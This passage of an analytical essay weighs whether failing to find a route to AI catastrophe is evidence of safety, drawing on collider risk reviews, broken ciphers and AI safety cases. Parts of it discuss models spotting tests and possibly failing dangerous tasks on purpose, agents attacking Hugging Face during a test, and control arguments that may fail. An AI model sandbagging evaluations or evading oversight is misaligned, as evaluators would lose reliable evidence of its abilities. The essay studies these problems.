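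Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends. He expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. Both are medium-term forecasts. In a later essay for The Free Press, he says a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and he answers, "Not much." He may be right on every point, but if nobody can foresee such things, he can't either.

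Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September 2026 Cowen had been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that one could invest in. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares, and paid off well. The challenge is a fair test of beliefs about the next few years of AI progress, but a poor one of beliefs about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

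### Alexander's three readings

Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people had reasoned this way for years about when powerful AI would arrive, treating "nobody knows when" as though it meant "not soon".

He wanted to answer the best version of Cowen's argument but wasn't sure what it was, so he tried three.

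One version of the argument relies on base rates. According to this version, things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so we should need a strong case before thinking that AI will, and nobody has one in such an uncertain situation. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship was safe. We have no record of alien visits or of AI systems more capable than humans, so we can't take a base rate for either.

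Someone could reply that there have been a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed us, which gives a base rate of about 0 per cent. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times in human evolution, wiping them out each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. This history is doubtful, since fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years. But he offers it only to show how easy it is to find a comparison that gives the answer you want. Anyone who relies on a base rate has to explain why that comparison is the right one, and he complains that Cowen hasn't.

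Another version of the argument wrongly assumes that every outcome on a list is equally specific and equally likely. On that assumption, if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. Alexander lists things the aliens might want, such as to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. If we counted this way, we could make the danger seem as small as we liked by adding to the list. But "They want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a visit to hand out ritual gingerbread, so the two shouldn't count equally.

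Under the last version, anything that nobody can prove has zero chance of happening. Alexander gives an example from the early weeks of COVID-19. He says doctors found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could pass between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. This is the least fair of the three readings of Cowen, because he calls extinction a possibility, but some other sceptics come closer to this view.

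Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 per cent. He stresses that this means we will probably survive, and that the reasoning he criticises would still be fallacious if AI turned out well.

His claim that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent is weaker. He says that anyone who gives another number is relying on more than uncertainty. But suppose we are totally uncertain about AI and consider three statements: it will kill everyone, it will make everyone rich, and it will make little difference. At most one can be true, so they can't each have a probability of 50 per cent. This is the same problem he found with counting possibilities. Total ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 1 per cent or 50 per cent, because the answer depends on how we divide up the future.

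An argument by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar difficulty. His *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argues that if we were radically agnostic, we should expect a bad outcome, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we value. But the outcome, like an AI's goals, needn't be a random draw. He is more convincing when he argues that someone could have foreseen the effects of fire. They might have predicted that humans would spread over the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need, without being able to describe a single city.

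### The best defence of Cowen

Cowen may have been defending a policy rather than arguing that the probability of catastrophe is low. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, reads him as saying that our civilisation was built by people who tried new things without being able to predict the results, that this has worked well, and that we should carry on. On that reading, the argument is about which rule to follow when nobody can calculate the odds, and it isn't a fallacy. The evidence for it is several centuries of rising prosperity.

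In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist Noah Smith gives another reason to favor such a rule. People could fear unforeseen disasters from almost any technology. They could fear, for example, that video games might entrance us so thoroughly that we stop having children, or that universal literacy may already have doomed humanity to die out slowly. If the mere possibility of such a disaster were enough to stop us, we would never invent anything.

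Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this. He thinks almost every invention of the past 10,000 years was good, that governments now obstruct far too many, and that the world should go ahead even with systems like GPT-4, the best model when he was writing. He makes an exception for AI more intelligent than people, because he doesn't think it would be a tool. So he and Cowen disagree mainly about whether a rule that worked for printing presses applies to something that might act for itself. The success of past inventions can't settle this, because none of them could act for themselves.

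Another, more general defence of refusing to calculate is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, which applies when nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on a risk. Ngo thinks this attitude is reasonable about the distant future, because the hardest part may be knowing which questions to ask. Somebody in 1450 who gave careful odds on how printing would affect the incomes of scribes would have been answering the wrong question. According to *Wizards and prophets of AI*, the deepest disagreement in the debate is between people who think they understand intelligence well enough to say what a superior one would do and people who see too many unknown unknowns.

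The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more careful version of the second view. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities are speculation presented as measurement, and that governments shouldn't base decisions on them. They acknowledge that threats to human existence are bound to be somewhat speculative, since concrete evidence may come too late.

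If they are right, we should ignore both Alexander's 33 per cent and Ng's one in ten million. The unreliability of such estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher says he often can't tell whether colleagues who dismiss the danger believe that it is negligible or that we should ignore it even though it isn't. Uncertainty doesn't support the belief that the danger is negligible, though it could perhaps support ignoring it, given an argument like Cowen's about what has worked before.

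### What you believe if your model is wrong

Another comment on Ngo's post explains what doubt about one's own reasoning should do. If you distrust your model of AI, you fall back on whatever you would have believed without it, so the doubt is reassuring only if that other belief is. In symbols, if t is your trust in the model,

P(catastrophe) = t × P(catastrophe, if the model is right) + (1 − t) × P(catastrophe, if it is wrong)

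Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but he gives the model only 50 per cent weight. His overall estimate should be 45.5 per cent if he would otherwise have said 1 per cent, and 70 per cent if he would otherwise have said 50 per cent.

Confident sceptics are more exposed to this kind of doubt. Suppose a sceptic's model gives a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, she is 90 per cent sure of the model, and without it she would have said 10 per cent. Her overall estimate should be

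0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

This is more than ten times her model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. To defend an estimate close to 0.1 per cent, she would need either to be much more confident in her model or to have a separate reason to think catastrophe is unlikely.

### When a wider spread means more danger

We can now say more exactly when unpredictability makes a catastrophe less likely. Imagine that we could measure AI capability in units, and that AI becomes dangerous above some level. We have a best guess about the level AI will reach by a certain date, but it might turn out higher or lower. Suppose the possibilities follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. The chance of crossing the danger level is

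P(crossing) = 1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

where T is the level at which danger begins, m is the level we expect, and s is the spread (the standard deviation), which is larger when we are less certain. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Where danger begins | Spread of 1 unit | Spread of 2 units | Spread of 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units above the expected level | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
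| At the expected level | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units below the expected level | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

If we expect AI to stay below the danger level, greater uncertainty makes AI more likely to cross it. Doubling the spread of our forecast from 1 unit to 2, while keeping the same best guess, raises the chance almost sevenfold, from 2.3 per cent to 15.9 per cent. If we expect AI to pass the danger level, the same doubling lowers the chance from 97.7 per cent to 84.1 per cent.

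So in this model, someone who thinks AI will probably remain harmless can't cite its unpredictability as a reason to be more confident, and neither can someone who is nearly certain of doom. Radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists more optimistic, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's reply noticed.

The table also resolves Smith's worry about video games. If danger begins ten units above the expected level, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises the chance of reaching it from almost zero to about 1 in 3.5 million. Uncertainty therefore adds very little risk when the danger level is far away, though it matters a good deal when that level might be within reach. Arguing that AI belongs with video games requires evidence about AI itself, showing that it is far from the danger level.

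Epoch's index has moved so steadily that its spread a year ahead is probably small. Ganguli and colleagues' examples suggest that the spread is much larger for particular abilities, and a single ability, such as designing a pathogen, might be dangerous by itself. Someone who is reassured by the steady index may therefore be using a spread that is too small.

We also don't know where danger begins. If our uncertainty about that is independent of our uncertainty about AI's progress, and also follows a normal curve, the two combine as

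s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ is the spread for AI's progress and s₂ the spread for the danger level. With a spread of 1 unit for progress and about 1.7 for the danger level, the total is 2. We could therefore move from the first column of the table to the second without becoming any less certain about AI's progress, merely by admitting that we don't know how capable a dangerous system would have to be. Someone who can't describe any route to catastrophe is in a poor position to say where that level is.

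### Crossing a level is not yet a catastrophe

The model leaves out a great deal. Real forecasting errors may not be symmetrical, and capability isn't a single quantity. Most importantly, catastrophe depends on more than capability, and an ability may be less useful outside a test, as in the laboratory trial with novices. If one crossing in ten led to a catastrophe, the 2.3 and 15.9 per cent in the table would fall to about 0.2 and 1.6 per cent.

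That "one in ten" may depend on how predictable AI is. One reader of Ngo's post says being unable to predict AI makes him more pessimistic, because it is hard to make a system safe if you can't foresee even basic facts about it, such as when it will understand its own situation. Developers need to see a dangerous ability coming to delay a release or tighten their security in time. But unpredictability can also make it harder for anyone, human or machine, to carry out a long plan.

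In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that uncertainty about a *chain* of steps makes the danger look smaller. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, and he says that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

To see how this could work, suppose a catastrophe needs four things to go wrong. We don't know how likely each one is. It could be 90 per cent or 10 per cent, with an even chance of either, and the four are independent. In the middling case, where two are likely and two are unlikely, the risk is

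0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8 per cent

There is an 11 in 16 chance that the risk is this low or lower, so Bates would be right to say that we probably live in a safe world. But there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four steps are likely, and then the risk is about 66 per cent. The average risk over all the cases is 6.25 per cent, and about two-thirds of it comes from the case in which all four steps are likely.

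Bates thinks that averages like this mislead, and prefers one that gives less weight to extreme cases. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of his essay, one reader says he greatly exaggerates how sure we should be about his method. Bates replies that he has fairly sound reasons for it, but that there is also a reasonable argument for the ordinary average. The ordinary average seems right for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If 16 people each faced one of the 16 cases, we would expect one of them to die, even though most of them were quite safe.

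The 6.25 per cent also depends on the four steps being independent. One fact, such as AI turning out far more capable than anyone expected, could make all four likely together. If the steps are always either all likely or all unlikely, with an even chance of each, the average risk rises to about 33 per cent, even though each step on its own is as likely as before.

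## When is a failed search good evidence of safety?

Physicists started up the world's most powerful particle collider, banks encrypt their customers' payments, and AI companies release new models, all partly because experts looked for a serious danger and didn't find one. Under the (1 − d) rule, how reassuring a failed search is depends on whether the experts would have found a danger if there had been one. The physicists have the strongest case, mainly because they relied least on thinking of every way a disaster could happen.

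### What cosmic rays rule out

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started up, some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same, or about a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand and destroy everything.

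CERN asked five physicists to review these fears. In their report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, point out that nature has been doing the same experiment for billions of years. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. About 5 × 10^−14 rays at or above the LHC's energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the number that have hit it is

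(5 × 10^−14) × (5 × 10^18) × (1.4 × 10^17) ≈ 3.5 × 10^22

The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two largest detectors over their planned lifetimes. Cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

This argument covers routes to catastrophe that nobody has imagined. If collisions at this energy could destroy a planet through some process unknown to physics, they would have destroyed Earth long ago. The physicists don't need to know the steps of such a process, because they have observed many of these collisions and none has destroyed a planet.

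The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost standing still, so anything the collision makes flies onward at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC collides two beams head-on, and what they make can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. To close this gap, the physicists had to go back to examining specific ways a catastrophe could happen. Ellis and colleagues argue that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, and had an electric charge, the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions like it. If it had no charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Sun, would have caught enough of them to be destroyed, but those stars still exist.

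So the cosmic-ray argument is completely general only for dangers that don't depend on speed, such as a vacuum bubble but not a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study critical of CERN, notes that the last step of the black hole argument depended on eight specific white dwarfs, and that a CERN committee nevertheless called the result "proof". It also asks why the 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating and the 2008 report relied on cosmic rays instead. Changing the argument but not the conclusion can be a bad sign, but here it seems an improvement, because the new argument relies on observable stars rather than on evaporation, which nobody had ever observed.

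### When the safety argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

It is the same adjustment that a sceptic should make for the chance that her model of AI is wrong. In their example, the report says one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Then

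P(X) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The real risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Extremely small numbers in a safety argument therefore mean very little, because nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports, for example, that one of the physicists who reviewed the LHC spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40.

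An earlier collider, the RHIC on Long Island, ran for five years on a safety report with a serious flaw. The report treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to ask the question would be on a planet that had survived. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in a key calculation behind the report. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to measure.

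But Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the argument, and lowered the upper limit on the risk from the two in a billion calculated for the RHIC to less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't make the danger real. The formula allows for this through P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is, and their one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Someone who thinks that colliders would be harmless even if every published argument were wrong will calculate a much smaller risk.

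Ng's estimate of a one in 10 million chance that AI will cause extinction is more exposed to this problem than any of the collider figures, because it comes from three guesses rather than measurements. If there is a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and a 1 per cent risk of extinction if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several arguments that don't share assumptions, so that one can hold if another fails. The black hole argument does this, since the evidence from stars is needed only if the physics of evaporation is wrong. They also suggest appointing a "red team" to try to show that the danger is real. CERN's review group had no red team. Four of its five members worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them had co-written the main paper the group relied on.

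### How often trusted ciphers fail

Cryptographers have no equivalent of the evidence that cosmic rays provide. For most ciphers that protect messages and payments, nobody can prove that there is no quick way to break them. People trust a cipher because many skilled attackers have tried for years to break it and failed, which makes cryptography the closest thing to a profession based on failed searches.

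It also keeps a record of how those searches turn out. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited cryptographers to submit systems that could withstand a quantum computer, and then asked everyone to attack them. Daniel J. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) reports that 33 of the 69 systems in the first round (48 per cent) had since turned out to be weaker than they were supposed to be. Attackers had found 21 of those failures by the end of the first round. Of the 48 systems still unbroken at that point, 12 (25 per cent) failed later.

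These figures give a rare direct estimate of d. The first round caught 21 of the 33 known failures, or 64 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the surviving systems may have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. So hundreds of experts in an open contest, all eager to break something, missed at least a third of the failures.

Of the systems that NIST chose for its second round, 36 per cent failed, a higher rate than among the unbroken systems in general. People may have attacked the chosen systems harder, in which case some of the others look sound only because nobody has paid them much attention. NIST may also have favoured fast, compact designs, which tend to have less margin for error.

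SIKE was the most dramatic failure. It was based on a scheme from 2011, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Twenty-five days later, Castryck and Decru (2022) published an attack in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* that broke SIKE's smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. According to Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, the first release of their program took about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three larger versions. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a much smaller practice version, which the attack broke in under five minutes.

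Eleven years of failing to break the scheme had been poor evidence that it was safe. The attack depended on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before the scheme existed, but few of the people who attacked ciphers knew it. There had been some warning, because other researchers had found attacks on variants of the scheme, as Castryck and Decru acknowledge in a later talk.

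HAWK, a digital signature system, had survived two years of expert review by 2026. That year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

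The Leiden researchers' own account makes the result look less surprising. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leo Ducas, one of the designers. Daan van Gent, who worked on one of them with Ludo Pulles, thinks they were one modest step short. The technical paper by Straznickas and Weis (2026) supports this, since the new attack uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key. A human researcher also reached similar results later the same week. Ducas says HAWK can still be secure with larger keys, but would then be too inefficient to compete.

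Two years of searching for a way to break HAWK had produced a series of near misses, so asking how close anyone had come would have revealed more than asking whether anyone had succeeded. Cryptographers deliberately measure how close attacks come. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, scrambles a message in 10 rounds in its most common version, and researchers attack versions with fewer. The best attacks reach 7 rounds. Claude Mythos Preview made one of those 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could arrange. After a quarter of a century of attacks, cryptographers can measure AES's safety margin, whereas "no route to catastrophe has been found" comes with no measure of how near anyone got.

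Even AES is safe only against the kind of attack that this search covers. Anthropic says its model found flaws in several widely used cryptographic libraries, where the mathematics was sound but programmers had made mistakes in the code. An attacker may be able to exploit such mistakes without breaking the cipher.

### Arguing that an AI system can't do it

AI companies increasingly defend the release of a model with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that such a case for AI could contain in *Safety Cases* (2024):

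- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures that restrain it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it behaves well.
- Deference: other AI systems, which we have reason to believe, judge that it is safe.

Developers will have to move down the list as AI becomes more powerful. An inability argument is the simplest, and of the arguments professionals make about AI, it is the closest to an argument from failure of imagination. It doesn't require knowing a system's goals.

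In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for a safety case, using hacking as the example. Developers first list the routes by which the model could lead to serious harm. They then choose tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each route, decide how to run the tests, and argue from the model's failures that it couldn't cause the harm in practice. This is much better evidence than a sceptic's "I can't see how", because anybody can inspect the list and repeat the tests. But it leaves untested any route that the developers didn't list.

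Evaluators can test for an ability that many routes to catastrophe would need, including routes nobody has described. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, takes roughly this approach. The company thinks rare expert talent is what limits the development of new weapons, so it asks whether a model could functionally replace that talent. If the company is right about this limit, a model that can't replace the experts can't make any route that depends on them possible, whatever the pathogen.

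In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It judged that the model had reached a lower threshold, CB-1, meaning that it could help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a report on testing that model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, described its finding on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

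These statements are specific and candid, but they suggest that the inability argument is getting weaker. Anthropic also relied on a control argument, since it released the public version of the September model with safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI proposed that month that developers should make safety cases for training as well as for release. That would fill a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anybody had released them.

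### Tests that miss what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring the ability out. Anthropic's work on AES is an unusually clear example of the second. When a researcher first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks, the model made little effort and reported that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its type. If this had been a safety test, the tester might have recorded that the model couldn't do the task. Instead, the researcher told it in a few badly typed messages to stop looking for easy wins and do proper research. After several days and about a billion tokens (word fragments) of output, it had a better attack than any human had published.

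The model's first answer was that experts had studied AES for 25 years, so there was probably nothing to find and it wasn't worth looking. This argument from a failed search is reasonable for the full cipher, but it was wrong about the 7-round version.

The episode also shows how much effort it can take to find out what a model can do. Few safety tests give a model several days and $100,000 for one task, but a government or a rich criminal group might. Checking the result can take longer than getting it. Two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct.

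A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so. A model that could do this and had a reason to look harmless might fail a dangerous task on purpose. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the problem isn't distorting results much yet. He expects later models to get better at spotting tests while mentioning them less often, which would give testers less warning as the problem grows.

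### Tests at their ceiling

A test can also be too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones.

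To make an inability argument, a developer needs a test that the model could pass but doesn't. Once the model passes every test, the tests no longer set an upper limit on what it can do. METR's tasks can show that a model is capable of a day or two of skilled work, but they can't show that it is incapable of a month's, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't show that a man weighs less than 150.

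Harder tests are the obvious answer, but they are slow and expensive to make. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the independent group MCNAIR checked the public evidence for Anthropic's September judgement. The newest automated test for CB-2 it could find was a task about designing RNA sequences. Anthropic had introduced that task in May with an older model. MCNAIR says the assessment depends on labour-intensive evaluations, which are hard to repeat for every new model when a company releases several in a summer.

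*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail, because future systems will have the abilities in question. It predicts that control arguments will also fail once AI is comparable to human experts, because they assume that a team of people playing the attacker can find anything the AI could. Developers would then have to show that a system capable of causing a disaster won't cause one. A failed search for a route to disaster can't show this, because everyone would already agree that a route exists.

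### Five conditions

Colliders, ciphers and AI tests suggest five conditions that make a failed search good evidence of safety. A search doesn't need to meet all five, and meeting the last can provide most of the evidence by itself. The table applies the conditions to the physicists' case for the LHC, the cryptographers' case for AES, and the claim that there is no route from AI to catastrophe. It assesses that last claim separately for present systems and for future ones far more capable than people.

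| Condition | LHC | AES | AI now | Far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert searchers who want to find a danger | Partly | Yes | Partly | Possible, with effort |
| A bounded space of routes | Yes | Mostly | For some harms | No |
| Feedback on past misses | Some | Yes | Some | Very little |
| Searchers at least as able as the threat | No opponent | So far | Mostly | Not if only people search |
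| Evidence that doesn't depend on naming routes | Yes | No | Some, against extinction | None yet |

**A failed search is better evidence of safety when the searchers are experts who want to find a danger.** A cryptographer who breaks a well-known cipher becomes famous. Hardly anybody gets that kind of reward for finding a workable route from AI to catastrophe, and a responsible person who found one might not publish it. Companies do most of the testing of their own models, and they would rather sell a model than find a danger in it. RAND's study of extinction was serious, but it had only three authors. This condition is the easiest to improve, because governments could pay outsiders to search for dangers and give them a confidential place to report what they find.

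A failed search is better evidence of safety when the possible routes to harm are limited. An attack on AES has to recover secret information from a precisely defined calculation, so it is clear what would count as success. "Catastrophe" has no such definition. The search becomes much smaller if we ask only about one kind of harm, such as new biological weapons, and if every route to it passes through one bottleneck. For present systems, claims like "this model can't replace a weapons expert" therefore deserve much more trust than "there is no route to catastrophe". We don't know where the bottlenecks would be for a system that could discover new science.

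**Feedback on past misses.** We can estimate d for the NIST competition only because later attackers found what earlier ones had missed, and published it. AI developers get some similar feedback. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could ask which of their tests should have predicted it. But the missed incidents that people learn from are small and caused by current models, and a record of how well tests predicted those incidents may not apply to a system that works differently.

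**The searchers must be at least as able as the threat.** An intelligent opponent, unlike the physical processes that could cause a collider disaster, can choose a route because the searchers overlooked it. Even a search that found 95 per cent of the routes might protect nobody if the opponent can find one of the rest. Present AI systems are still worse than human experts at much of what a catastrophe would take, including practical laboratory work. But HAWK shows that their abilities are uneven, and in cryptography a model has already found an attack that specialists had narrowly missed. Without help from AI they could trust, people searching for a superintelligence's routes would fail this condition by definition.

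Some evidence of safety doesn't depend on naming the routes to catastrophe. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for several years, and civilisation has survived. This is weak evidence of the same kind that cosmic rays gave for the safety of the LHC. It covers routes nobody has imagined, but only those that ordinary use would set off, and only in models that people have already used in this way. Each new model, and each new thing a model is connected to, is a different experiment. A collider run at twice the energy would also have needed a new calculation, but physicists could have done it quickly because cosmic rays reach far higher energies than the LHC, whereas there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

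AI's dependence on human workers, which Richards and colleagues described, is better evidence of safety, but only from extinction. While it lasts, this dependence counts against routes to extinction that nobody has named as well as known ones.

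## Who has to prove what when no route can be named?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone has searched well enough to show whether a catastrophe is possible. Some people think whoever warns of a catastrophe must first describe a route to it, while others think whoever builds a powerful new system must first show that it is safe. Neither side can prove its case yet, so whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose.

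### Asking for a route

One reason to ask for a route is fairness, since nobody can disprove a danger that nobody has described. Ng made this complaint when he compared AI extinction to an alien attack. Another reason is that it's unclear what to do about an unspecified danger. If the worry is a virus designed with AI, a government can stockpile masks and regulate the companies that make DNA to order, but the masks may be useless against a danger nobody has thought of.

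The second reason shows that a vague warning is hard to use, but not that it is false. A doctor who can't identify an illness doesn't know which drug to prescribe, but she can still keep the patient in hospital and watch for changes.

### Asking for proof of safety

Medicines are the best precedent for making the builder prove safety first. In 1937 an American company, Massengill, dissolved a popular antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was toxic, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Since then, manufacturers have had to test new drugs even if nobody has explained how those drugs might hurt people.

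Safety cases apply the same idea to AI. This seems fair, because developers know their systems best and profit from them, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm never agreed to the risk.

But regulators approve medicines after trials of limited size, without asking drug companies to prove that there are no unknown side effects, and they often learn of serious ones later. If AI developers had to prove that no unlisted route to catastrophe exists, they would be in the same position as Ng with his aliens. Either side can win by setting the other's standard of proof high enough, so how much evidence is enough matters more than who has to provide it first.

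### By what route do we survive?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the sceptics' demand round. They start from a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false, and they ask which one and why. They find four main ways it could happen:

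- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Each of these "survival stories" has its own difficulties. A lasting ban, for example, would need the whole world to agree, even though each country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful.

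If any one of the four succeeds, we survive. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
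| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The four middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. They must mean that the pessimist thinks *destruction* 6,561 times likelier, because the two chances of survival, 99.99 and 34 per cent, differ only by a factor of about three.)

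Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence inappropriate and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". This figure isn't comparable with Ng's one in ten million, because it covers a few thousand years rather than a hundred and includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction.

The estimate also depends on how one divides up the ways to survive. If the moderate optimist treated the two plateaus as a single story with an even chance of success, her estimate of the risk would double to 12.5 per cent. If she instead kept all four stories and added a fifth, in which a powerful and hostile AI escapes detection but fails to destroy us, and gave that an even chance too, her estimate would halve to about 3.1 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one could add other stories, but see no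 obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist.

The missing fifth story matters because many sceptics believe it. In the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues say they won't focus on exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. They define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten our survival. A sceptic who doubts that any system could have those capabilities can call that a technical plateau, but the definition gives him no reason to change his mind.

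Their question is still worth asking anyone who only says "I can't see how it would happen", since that isn't a survival story. Some sceptics do have one. Marcus, for instance, has argued that developers won't reach human-level AI just by making language models larger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter more over decades than over millennia.

However, people can just as easily fail to imagine how they will survive. Ehrlich couldn't describe how the world would avoid mass famine in the 1970s, but it did. If failing to find a route to catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, then failing to find a route to survival is weak evidence of doom, for the same reason.

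### Putting a number on the unforeseen

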